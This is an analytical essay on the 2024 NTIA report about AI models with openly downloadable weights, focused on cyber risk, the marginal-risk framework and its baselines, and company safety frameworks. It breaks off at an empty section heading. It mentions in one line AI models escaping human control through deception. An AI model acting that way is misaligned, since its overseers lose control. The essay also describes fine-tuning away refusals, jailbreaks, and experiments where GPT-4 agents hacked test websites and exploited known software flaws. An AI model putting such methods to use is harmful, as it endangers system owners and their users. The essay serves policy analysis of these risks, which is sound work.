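# Cyber risk in the 2024 NTIA report on foundation models with widely available weights

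## What is the NTIA report, and why was it written?

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* is a report to President Biden about powerful AI models that anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, published it on 30 July 2024. Biden had ordered the report in October 2023 to get advice on whether the government should stop developers from publishing such models, encourage them to publish, or wait and monitor.

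NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It recommended that the government not restrict the publication of model weights for now, but monitor the risks and build the capacity to act if they grew.

The report covers competition, research, geopolitics and abusive imagery as well as security. NTIA considered two dangers to public safety. One is that models could help non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other is that they could enable offensive cyber operations, which means breaking into or damaging other people's computer systems.

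### Weights, and two ways of using a model

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the model on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. After training, the weights largely determine how the model responds to any input. Training a leading model takes vast resources, but anyone who has its weights can skip that step, as NTIA (2024) explained in the press release that opened its public consultation.

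Most people who use AI never handle the weights. They type a prompt into a web page, or use a program that sends it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software call another. The model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. A model that its developer offers only in this way is a closed-weight model.

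An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so users can run it without going through the developer. NTIA usually calls these "open foundation models". When the report came out, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and others had released such models, though not always their most advanced ones.

Between keeping weights private and releasing them to everyone, a developer can give them only to vetted researchers, or widen access in stages so that problems have time to emerge. A licence can forbid certain uses, though NTIA concedes that such terms are hard to enforce. The report is about the most open case, in which anyone can download the weights from the internet.

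### What changes when a developer releases the weights

NTIA names three consequences of release, and most of its later reasoning about security rests on them.

First, users can customise the model in ways the developer never planned. The most common method is fine-tuning, which continues the training briefly on a new, much smaller set of examples. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, pruning removes some of them, and merging combines several models into one. These methods typically take far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen.

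Users can also customise a model to remove its safeguards, the measures meant to prevent misuse. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for malicious code, but a user with the weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing. Once one skilled person has done this and shared the altered model, others can download it without needing the same skill.

NTIA acknowledges that safeguards on closed-weight models can also be bypassed. People "jailbreak" these models with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, which can also weaken its refusals. But the developer of a closed-weight model can respond by screening the data that customers send or mixing safety examples into their fine-tuning. NTIA judged that these countermeasures do not reliably work once the weights are public.

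The second consequence of releasing weights is that the developer cannot take them back, and cannot see or moderate what people do with them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it. NTIA's example is the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point that anyone could shut down.

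Third, users can run the model privately, on their own or rented machines. This lets a hospital or a bank use the model without sending confidential records to an AI company, but it also means that nobody is in a position to notice misuse. NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work. When a small model runs on a laptop, there is no data centre operator to receive such a request.

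Someone who copies a closed model's weights without the developer's permission can also fine-tune them, keep them permanently and run them in private. The difference, at least at first, is that fewer people have a copy. NTIA doesn't make this point, but one of the two sources it cites for the removal of safeguards is a March 2023 news story about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model.

### The order behind the report

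By 2023 the AI industry openly disagreed about whether models should be open or closed. OpenAI and others argued for keeping models' inner workings closed to guard against misuse. Others, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied for openness as better for innovation. According to *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024), the NTIA report was the US government's first to examine the dispute.

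The White House required the report in section 4.6 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), an order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The section says that publishing weights can bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and names one such risk, the removal of safeguards. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and send the President a report on the benefits and risks, with recommendations on policy and regulation. The Secretary was to act through the head of NTIA and consult the Secretary of State.

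Section 4.6 covers only weights that are "widely available". Section 4.2 of the same order dealt with the security of unpublished weights, and required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government how they were protecting the weights. This split partly explains why the NTIA report has so little on theft.

The order also fixed which models NTIA had to consider. A "dual-use foundation model" must, under section 3(k), meet all of these conditions:

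- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without labels that people have added);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, which for present purposes are the same thing as weights;
- it is useful across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety.

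The three examples given of such tasks are making it substantially easier for non-experts to get weapons of mass destruction, enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities across many kinds of target, and escaping human control through deception. The second example concerns cyber risk. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and exploitation is using it, usually by writing code that takes advantage of the flaw to gain access. The second example sets a high bar. A model that merely writes convincing scam emails does not meet it, because writing them doesn't involve finding or exploiting software flaws.

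A model still meets the definition if its developer supplies it with safeguards that try to keep users from its dangerous abilities, because the definition depends on what the model can do or could easily be modified to do. This is clearly the right test for open-weight models, since users can remove a model's refusals with little effort, but the definition applies equally to closed-weight models.

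The size condition has held up less well. NTIA read "tens of billions" as a minimum of 10 billion parameters, and listed as a limitation of its work that many capable open-weight models are smaller than that. It gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion parameters and beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Only Llama 2 70B was large enough to meet the definition.

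NTIA seems to have applied the size condition more strictly than the condition about danger. It uses "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, while admitting that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities. It calls Mixtral 8x7b a dual-use foundation model in passing, without offering evidence there that Mixtral was good at any of the dangerous tasks listed in the definition. It is unclear how many of the open-weight models of 2024 met the full definition. But the looser usage let NTIA discuss models that people were using, so perhaps it was the sensible choice.

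### What NTIA asked the public

NTIA announced its request for comment on 21 February 2024. The text appeared five days later in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal of official notices, and comments were due by 27 March. It contained nine questions, most with several parts, on topics including the meaning of "open", licensing, and relations with other countries.

NTIA received 332 written comments and held two public events. Commenters included Meta, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, GitHub, Mozilla, civil liberties groups and academics. Many commenters had a commercial or professional stake in the outcome. NTIA based its findings "in large part" on this feedback, along with the existing literature. Commenters generally agreed that NTIA should judge open weights by their marginal risk, which is roughly the risk they add to what closed models and other technologies already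 pose. NTIA adopted this approach.

Did the request ask about the security of weights that developers mean to keep to themselves? It did, though from an angle. The word "theft" appears in none of the questions. These are the ones in the Federal Register that come nearest:

- Question 1(a) asked for evidence or historical examples of whether the weights of models like today's closed ones were likely to become widely available.
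- Question 2 asked how the risks of publishing weights compare with the risks of non-public weights.
- Question 5(b) asked, among other things, about safeguards that would "ensure that model weights do not become available".
- Question 5(d) asked whether anyone could regain control of weights that had become widely available "either inadvertently or purposely", at what cost and how reliably.
- Question 5(e) asked which secure storage practices might be necessary to prevent "unintentional distribution".
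- Question 7(a) asked what security, legal or other measures could reliably prevent wide availability.

Commenters could therefore discuss stolen weights under several of the request's questions, and the request also invited answers to questions that NTIA had not asked. Question 5(e) is the closest fit. Its phrase "unintentional distribution" covers theft, since the developer did not intend it, although the phrase more readily suggests an employee's mistake.

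Still, nearly all of these questions rest on the assumption that the harm begins when weights become available to everyone. Most of them don't cover a case where a foreign intelligence service copies a model and keeps the copy to itself. Question 2 could, since it mentions the risks of non-public weights in general terms, but its sub-questions are about what people might do with published ones. This is not a serious fault in the request, because section 4.6 was itself limited to published weights, but it does mean that NTIA gathered its evidence with published weights in mind.

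### Legal standing

The report is advice to the President and is not legally binding. In the accompanying press release, NTIA (2024) describes itself as the agency that "advises the President on telecommunications and information policy issues". The report gave developers no new duties and officials no new powers, so a company planning to publish a model's weights faced the same law in August 2024 as it had in June.

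NTIA's recommendations depend on others to act. The report says that if the government wanted to restrict the release of weights, it might be able to use existing statutes, though it names only the Export Administration Act, or it might have to ask Congress for authority. NTIA did not examine in detail which powers would be enough. Some commenters had argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software, and NTIA left that question for later legal analysis. It also wrote that the government should defer to other agencies already monitoring AI risks in their own fields. That is a considerable concession in cybersecurity, where most of the expertise lies outside NTIA.

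The government should refrain from restricting the weights of "currently available systems", according to the fact sheet in which NTIA (2024) summarised its recommendations. This advice was narrower than "embracing openness", the phrase in the press release, and NTIA made no promise about more capable future models. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had called for the report, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

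## How does the report define marginal risk?

NTIA defines marginal risk as the additional risk that widely available weights bring compared with closed-weight models or other technologies. The same definition covers benefits, so a use that closed models serve equally well does not count in favour of openness. NTIA wanted to avoid rules that treat open-weight models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. If an attacker can learn a technique from a search engine as easily as from an open-weight model, a rule aimed only at open-weight models would burden their developers but do little to hinder the attacker.

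NTIA then sets three conditions and treats a risk as marginal only if it meets all three. This test is considerably stricter than the one-sentence definition.

### The three conditions

For example, a user could give an open-weight model a program's source code and ask it to find flaws that an attacker could use to break in. Defenders want such a model as much as attackers do, because it shows them which flaws to fix.

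Under the first condition, the risk must be greater than that from similar models whose weights are not public. If the developer of a closed-weight model lets anyone use it to find the same flaws, then flaw-finding is not a marginal risk of open weights, however much damage it does. Anything that depends on having the weights still counts, such as removing the model's refusals or searching for flaws unobserved.

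The remaining marginal risk depends on how well the closed developer's safeguards work, and they may not work well against searches for software flaws. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that looking for flaws is not necessarily misuse, so the developer has to tell legitimate searches from malicious ones. A company checking its own code and a criminal checking someone else's may send almost identical requests. If the developer allows both, open weights add less risk.

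Under the second condition, the risk must exceed that from anything else an attacker might use, whether non-AI technologies or AI models below NTIA's minimum of 10 billion parameters. Programmers have long found flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of malformed input until something crashes. Flaws that a fuzzer or a model with eight billion parameters would have found anyway don't count towards marginal risk.

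The report compares large models with small ones. As small models get better at finding flaws, the gap shrinks and large models look less risky by this measure, even though attackers are better off than before. The comparison makes sense for a government that is considering restrictions on large models only, since those restrictions would achieve less as the gap shrinks.

The third condition is that future releases of weights must add risk beyond that of the weights already published. Because release is permanent, a restriction does the most good when it applies to models that are not yet out. NTIA therefore wants the government to assess whether future models would be substantially more dangerous than the ones people can already download. For example, if a downloadable model already finds a certain flaw, a second model adds no marginal risk by finding it too.

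NTIA says this last condition matters most for policies that restrict the publication of weights. Other policies can respond to models already in circulation. For example, a government might pay for hospitals to patch their software faster because attackers already have a model that is good at finding flaws.

### A numerical example

In this invented example, a test contains 100 flaws in widely used software, and a moderately skilled attacker finds 60 of them with a new open-weight model. The table shows how many the same attacker would find with other tools, assuming those flaws are all among the 60.

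| What the attacker could use instead | Flaws found | Flaws the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools, such as fuzzers and search engines | 15 | 45 |
| A small open-weight model with eight billion parameters | 30 | 30 |
| A closed-weight model with its safeguards working | 40 | 20 |
| The best large open-weight model already released | 51 | 9 |

The same model therefore adds either 45 flaws or 9, depending on the baseline. NTIA doesn't make this calculation, but its conditions apply together, so the natural reading is that the strongest alternative sets the baseline and the marginal risk is 9 flaws.

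A model's marginal risk can fall even as attackers become more capable. If a rival releases an open-weight model that finds the same 60 flaws a week before the new model comes out, the new model's marginal risk falls to zero, though the model itself hasn't changed. The same happens if the closed-weight model could find 70 flaws without its safeguards and attackers learn to jailbreak it reliably, because the new model then no longer meets the first condition.

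The number of flaws is a rough measure of risk, which also depends on how many people attack, what the flaws expose and how quickly defenders fix them. But the example shows that "the marginal risk is low" means little without a baseline. It is useful to compare the model both with ordinary tools, which measures how much AI has changed the attacker's position, and with the best released model, which measures what the government would achieve by blocking this one release.

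A month before NTIA's report came out, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raised the same difficulty. It recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens rather than creates, such as cyberattacks, and measuring the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But it also says that the right baseline is often unclear. The baseline could exclude today's AI systems, include all of them, or include all except the company's own. For restrictions on publishing weights, NTIA's third condition partly resolves this by including existing open-weight models in the baseline, whoever made them.

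### Where the idea came from

Kapoor and colleagues dated their paper 27 February 2024, the day after NTIA's questions appeared in the Federal Register, and NTIA's report cites it as a source for marginal risk. Its 25 authors worked at universities, companies and nonprofits. They ask what additional risk society faces because of open models, relative to "pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". To find out, they adapt a method that computer security specialists use, called threat modelling, and divide it into six steps. They work through the steps for automated flaw-finding:

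1. Identify the threat. The analyst says what the misuse is, how it would happen, and who would do it with what resources. For flaw-finding, the attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or teams that a state sponsors.
2. Describe the existing risk, leaving open models out. Attackers already have fuzzers and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing whether a system can withstand a break-in. They also need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
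3. Describe the existing defences, again leaving open models out. Organisations layer their defences so that one flaw does not expose everything. They search their own software for flaws, and some pay outsiders to report them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those existing risks and defences. An analyst who compares open models with closed ones at this step has to check how well the closed models' safeguards really work.
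5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use language models too, for instance to make a fuzzer test more of a program.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For flaw-finding, the authors assume that defenders will keep having better access to the best tools and will invest in using them. They also assume that the balance between attack and defence will not change dramatically as models improve.

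They therefore judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low at the time. But when they applied the same method to digitally altered sexual images of people who had not consented, they found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences. They also used the method to review seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the seven analyses incomplete, though they stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed.

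The six steps describe how to investigate a risk, whereas NTIA's three conditions determine which risks count. The conditions do not mention defences, which matters a great deal for flaw-finding because nine extra flaws are much less worrying if defenders run the model first and fix them. NTIA could still count this defensive use as a benefit, but a reader who looked only at the three conditions would miss it.

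The baselines also differ. In their second and third steps, Kapoor and colleagues describe a world without open models, so existing open models do not make the next one look safer. NTIA's third condition includes existing open models in the baseline. This does not contradict Kapoor and colleagues, who allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones. But the third condition is not one of their six steps, and it causes most of the trouble with rising baselines.

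Kapoor and colleagues also list limits of their framework that apply equally to NTIA's conditions. The framework does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, or consider the downsides of withholding it. It cannot account for risks that nobody has anticipated. It also cannot make developers and online platforms coordinate, even when it shows that they need to.

NTIA supports its statement about general agreement on this approach with a footnote that cites 17 of the 332 written comments, plus a joint letter from civil society organisations. The 17 commenters include Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so companies that publish weights were not the only ones asking for it.

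The 17 commenters weren't all asking for the same thing, though. Meta wanted comparisons with older technologies and closed models. The Center for Democracy and Technology added smaller models that would be harder to control. Databricks, a data and AI company, used the term while asserting that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks. In the passages NTIA quotes, no commenter plainly asks for a comparison with open weights already released, although Microsoft's phrase "existing systems" could include them. The 17 were also not entirely independent of the academic paper. Bommasani and co-authors sent their own comment, and people who worked at GitHub, Meta and the Center for Democracy and Technology helped write the paper in a personal capacity. The agreement seems real, but the footnote is weak evidence of how widely commenters shared it.

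### When small increases add up

In the earlier invented example, the government could allow any release that finds at most ten more flaws than the best open-weight model already released. Attackers start with only ordinary tools, which find 15 flaws. Developers then publish five models in turn, which find 24, 33, 42, 51 and 60. Each raises the number found by nine, so it passes. Together they raise it by 45, which the government would never have allowed in one step, and none of the five reviews records that total.

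A developer could do this deliberately by publishing weaker versions first. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that AI companies can keep any increase in risk under a limit by taking smaller steps. The post adds that the number of developers multiplies the effect, so if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, it rises by about 10%. A commenter replied that harms can overlap, so once two developers are each very likely to cause a catastrophe, a third adds little. The post's author agreed that the original arithmetic was too simple. For flaw-finding, either view could be right, because the risks add up only to the extent that the models find different flaws.

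Several research papers have since made the objection more carefully. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with available ones can be useful for assessing a particular release, but warns that the overall risk from AI could easily grow exponentially if existing models are the baseline. It says that decisions to release open weights cannot depend on comparisons with a developer's previous open release, which it calls a "slippery slope". The recommendation is about developers, not NTIA, but NTIA's third condition relies on much the same comparison.

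*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, distinguishes a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI (such as one with only the technology of 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and lists developers' inconsistent choice of baseline among the field's unsolved problems. It notes that traditional risk management avoids the problem by estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, before and after precautions, without comparing the product to anyone else's.

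NTIA anticipated part of the objection. It says its approach does not mean that distributing an unsafe open model is wise just because "other equally unsafe systems already exist". It adds that governments and developers should manage the risks of both open and closed models.

The statement about equally unsafe systems is sensible, but the third condition is inconsistent with it. Under that condition, a model exactly as dangerous as one already available has no marginal risk, and marginal risks are the ones NTIA assesses when it forms its recommendations. NTIA considers such a release unwise, but has no way to count it against the developer under this method.

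There is still a good argument for the third condition. If attackers can already download a model that finds 60 flaws, blocking a second one achieves very little, and the government would give up the second model's benefits for almost no gain in security. Comparing a model with existing weights is the right test for a decision about one release, but it should not be the only test. A government that also measured each model against a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2023, would see the total rise from 15 to 60 and could decide in advance how large a rise to allow. It could then block the third or fourth model, when doing so would still have made a difference.

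Measuring risk against a fixed baseline is difficult but possible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk from several kinds of attack, including phishing, data theft and ransomware against small companies, assuming that attackers get no significant help from AI. It then estimates how much risk is added if every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. The estimates depend on many uncertain judgments, but a new release doesn't raise the baseline risk, whereas under NTIA's third condition it can.

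Other industries also compare new products with old ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The rule seems reasonable for railways because existing railways are already acceptably safe, but nobody has established that the open-weight models already in circulation are. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should release advanced models openly.

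### Companies that compare themselves with rivals

AI companies now reason similarly about their own models. Many have published safety frameworks, which describe how they test models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards those abilities require. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, counted thirteen organisations with such frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

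OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

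Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to Williams and colleagues, the first version, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with government. By October 2024, the company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

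Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, no longer commits the company to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, though it says this has not yet happened. The policy instead imposes duties to disclose. If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' systems, it must publish how its models compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. If that argument plays a major part, the company's board and a separate trust must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even where its own share of them is small, which is more than NTIA's conditions require. However,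 none of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about offensive cyber operations.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* cautiously welcomes this change, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In the other frameworks, the comparison mostly affects whether a model counts as dangerous. Williams and colleagues quote Amazon's threshold for offensive cyber operations, which depends on whether a model gives attackers material help beyond publicly available research or existing tools. Microsoft includes current open-weight models in its comparison, much as NTIA does. Meta's test is the hardest to meet, because a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies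 have models that find the same 60 flaws, each could say the other's model would have been enough. Google DeepMind's clause deals mainly with how well the company guards its weights, and says it may lower that protection if comparable public models have weaker security.

The companies argue that safeguards on one model do little good when attackers can turn to another. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say this argument holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely. A criminal may know a famous chatbot but have neither the hardware nor the patience to run an open-weight model. If the chatbot's developer relaxes its safeguards because the open-weight model exists, that criminal can use the chatbot for crime. A skilled attacker might use both models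 if each finds flaws that the other misses.

A company also has to show that the rival's model is as capable and that its safeguards are weaker, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can usually do this. Open-weight models are probably the easiest case, because anyone can download one, test it and see how quickly its refusals can be removed. So an open release is the event most likely to satisfy a clause like OpenAI's.

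This creates a problem for NTIA's first condition, which compares open-weight models with closed ones. If a developer publishes an open-weight model and closed developers relax their safeguards in response, the next open-weight model adds less to what attackers can get from closed models, so its marginal risk is lower. Each group uses the other's behaviour as its baseline, and both become less safe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a version of this in which companies act recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. OpenAI's and Anthropic's conditions are meant to prevent this, so it may not happen. But going by OpenAI's published conditions, the company itself judges whether it has met them.

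### Evidence about models that do not exist yet

NTIA acknowledges another weakness in its method. Researchers mostly test models that have already been released. Their results help set the baseline, but NTIA says they offer relatively little support for conclusions about the next release. The third condition concerns how much more dangerous that next release will be, so it requires the evidence that is hardest to get. NTIA adds that unless research and monitoring improve, evidence that would justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after the model is out. At that point, a developer could still tighten the safeguards on a closed-weight model, but it would be too late to do so for an open-weight one.

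This difficulty depends partly on who has access. In the invented example, the developer already has the weights, so before release it could test the new model, or let a government agency test it, and learn that it finds 60 flaws. What users will do after release is harder to predict, and after a year of fine-tuning by outsiders the same model might find 75. Closed-weight models can also give some warning, because a closed model that finds 60 flaws today shows that such a model is possible. NTIA's wording allows evidence about existing models where it supports a conclusion about what future models will be able to do.

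It is harder to decide what to do while the evidence is missing. "There is no evidence of marginal risk" can mean that researchers looked and found none, or that nobody was able to look. NTIA's three conditions don't distinguish between these cases or settle who should have to prove what. This matters because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction, but a developer cannot withdraw weights that turn out to be dangerous. But delay also has drawbacks, and NTIA's admission applies equally to benefits, so anyone who claims that the next open-weight model will do much more good than existing models lacks evidence too.

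## What did the report conclude about offensive cyber operations, and on what evidence?

NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter covers offensive cyber operations in about a page. NTIA wrote that the marginal risk of open-weight models "remains unclear" and probably varies with the kind of attack and what the attacker can already do. It thought phishing might gain the most from open weights in the near term.

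NTIA's conclusion was fair, but the evidence for it was limited. In the best experiments that NTIA cited, GPT-4, a closed-weight model from OpenAI, carried out some attacks by itself, while the open-weight models failed every task. These results suggest that the open-weight models of early 2024 added little to the danger, but are weak evidence about later models.

### The attacks NTIA considered

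NTIA thought that fine-tuning an open model might be more practical than bypassing a closed model's safeguards. It suggested that fine-tuning on cyber tasks would be especially useful to attackers who operate often enough to have plenty of training data and somewhere to experiment. This description seems to fit a state agency or an established criminal group better than a beginner.

The passage then covers four kinds of attack:

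- **Social engineering**, which means tricking people into giving away information or access. A model could write phishing emails automatically or imitate someone's voice.
- **Finding and exploiting software flaws** automatically.
- **Malware**, including viruses, ransomware (which locks a victim's data until they pay) and Trojans (which pose as ordinary programs).
- **Attacks on other AI models**, such as planting bad examples in their training data, slipping them hostile instructions, or extracting private data they have memorised.

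NTIA also worried that open-weight models might increase the number of attacks so much that law enforcement could no longer respond effectively, but it cited no source for this.

The list is broader than the risk NTIA set out to assess, which was the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities described in the executive order. It includes phishing, which falls outside that risk but is where NTIA expected the most uplift. Including phishing was sensible because a stolen password can do as much damage as a software flaw, but a reader could easily mistake a finding about scam emails for one about automated hacking.

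In a footnote on attacks against AI models, NTIA suggests that attackers could use an open-weight model to generate jailbreaking prompts that steal a closed model's weights. The only source it cites there is, judging by its title, about extracting training data rather than weights.

### Why NTIA doubted that open weights would change much

One of several reasons NTIA gave for doubt was that attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, even for people with few resources, so AI might only continue the trend. NTIA gave no figures for the trend. Even if it is real, it doesn't show that AI adds little risk, since AI could sustain the trend after other improvements run out.

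NTIA also argued that attackers already had free alternatives, citing Metasploit, a toolkit for breaking into computer systems, and closed models that can spot software flaws. This argument follows directly from NTIA's definition of marginal risk and is the strongest of the three. But it holds only if the free tools are about as useful to an attacker as an open-weight model would be, and NTIA did not compare them.

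Finally, NTIA suggested that hackers might not want to spend time and money fitting AI into methods that already work. This is plausible for an established ransomware gang, but less so for a newcomer, who has no old methods to update. It is also in tension with NTIA's earlier point that fine-tuning would especially help people who attack regularly, since they already have working methods. Both points could be true if the attackers who could benefit most are also the least interested.

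NTIA cites Kapoor and colleagues for this last argument, but they don't make it. The closest they come is to assume that defenders will invest in tools for finding flaws, which doesn't address what hackers will do. NTIA's claim about hackers' reluctance was therefore a guess, though a reasonable one.

### What GPT-4 could do in early 2024

The most informative sources in the footnotes are two experiments by researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The first, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), appeared six days before NTIA announced its consultation. The researchers tested ten language models as agents, connecting each one to software that let it take actions and see the results. The GPT-4 agent could operate a web browser, type commands into a terminal, run Python code and read six public documents about web hacking.

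The researchers set up 15 websites on isolated systems, each with a different vulnerability. They gave the agents a goal for each site, such as stealing private user information, but did not tell them what the vulnerability was. Each agent had five attempts per site and passed if any attempt succeeded, because a real attacker needs to get in only once.

GPT-4 succeeded on 11 of the 15 sites. The easiest tasks included SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the site's database runs them. In a much harder version, GPT-4 got almost no feedback but still worked out how the database was organised, then found and used a username and password. It failed on three of the five tasks the researchers rated hard. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, succeeded on one site, and the eight open-weight models succeeded on none.

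Fang and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and possibly neglected. It found one vulnerability, on a site that held no personal information. This result is much less alarming than 11 out of 15, and probably a better guide to what an attacker could have done with GPT-4 on the open internet.

Two months later, most of the same team turned to flaws in real software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues studied flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet patched. They collected 14 from a public database of known vulnerabilities and one from an academic paper. Hackers had used a form of the flaw from the academic paper to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws when given their public descriptions, but only one without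 them.

| Test (15 tasks each, best of five attempts) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Each of the eight open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, with no hint about the flaw | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Known flaws, with the public description | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Known flaws, without the description | 1 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4 was therefore much better at exploiting a flaw that someone else had described than at finding one in real software. When it was not given the descriptions, it identified the right flaw in five cases but could exploit only one of them. The immediate danger was to organisations slow to install updates, because anyone with a capable agent could use a public warning to build a working attack.

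Memorisation doesn't easily explain the result, because 11 of the 15 flaws dated from after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those. However, the agent could search the web, so it may sometimes have found instructions instead of working out the attack itself. The sample was also small, and Fang and colleagues included only open-source software flaws that they could reproduce. At OpenAI's request, they withheld their prompts from the public version, which made the results harder for others to check.

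Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful exploit costs $8.80 with GPT-4 and about $25 with a human expert, though they described these figures as rough. The saving is modest, but agents could still increase the volume of attacks, which worried NTIA, because an attacker can run a thousand copies of an agent much more easily than hire a thousand experts.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that in a follow-up study, a team of agents shared information and exploited vulnerabilities that were not yet public. NTIA's report cites only the two earlier studies.

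### What these experiments meant for open weights

The eight open-weight models failed mostly because they were bad at using tools and making plans. One of them, OpenChat 3.5, attempted the right kind of attack on the websites about a quarter of the time, but could not adjust when a site responded unexpectedly. Another had extra training on more than a million examples from GPT-4 and still scored zero. Fang and colleagues nevertheless expected open-weight models to become able to hack websites with further tuning. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since, so the zero scores apply only to models from early 2024.

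Only four of the eight models met NTIA's minimum of 10 billion parameters. The strongest evidence about the models within NTIA's scope therefore came from tests of four models on 30 tasks.

The study of known flaws also compared GPT-4 with free tools that attackers already had. Fang and colleagues tried two scanners, Metasploit and ZAP, and neither found or exploited any of the flaws. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the researchers could not run the scanners on several of the flaws, and neither tool is designed to plan and carry out an attack without a person directing it. Still, GPT-4 could do something these tools could not, so the existence of Metasploit would be a poor reason to dismiss the risk from an open-weight model as good as GPT-4.

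Fang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's public service did not block their hacking agents at the time. If anyone with an account could use GPT-4 to attack a website, an open-weight model with the same skill would have added much less risk beyond GPT-4 itself under NTIA's test. It would still have added some, because OpenAI could see what its users were doing and close their accounts.

NTIA accurately cited the website experiment as "initial evidence" about some closed-weight models. But it did not mention that every open-weight model tested had failed, which was the finding most relevant to its report and the one that best supported its caution about restrictions.

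NTIA cited the study of known flaws for its claim that fine-tuning could help attackers, but the study doesn't support that claim. Fang and colleagues did not fine-tune any model in it, and they mention fine-tuning only as a way other researchers had removed models' protections. The website study would have been a better citation, since it at least contains a prediction that fine-tuning would make open-weight models capable of hacking.

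### What the other sources support

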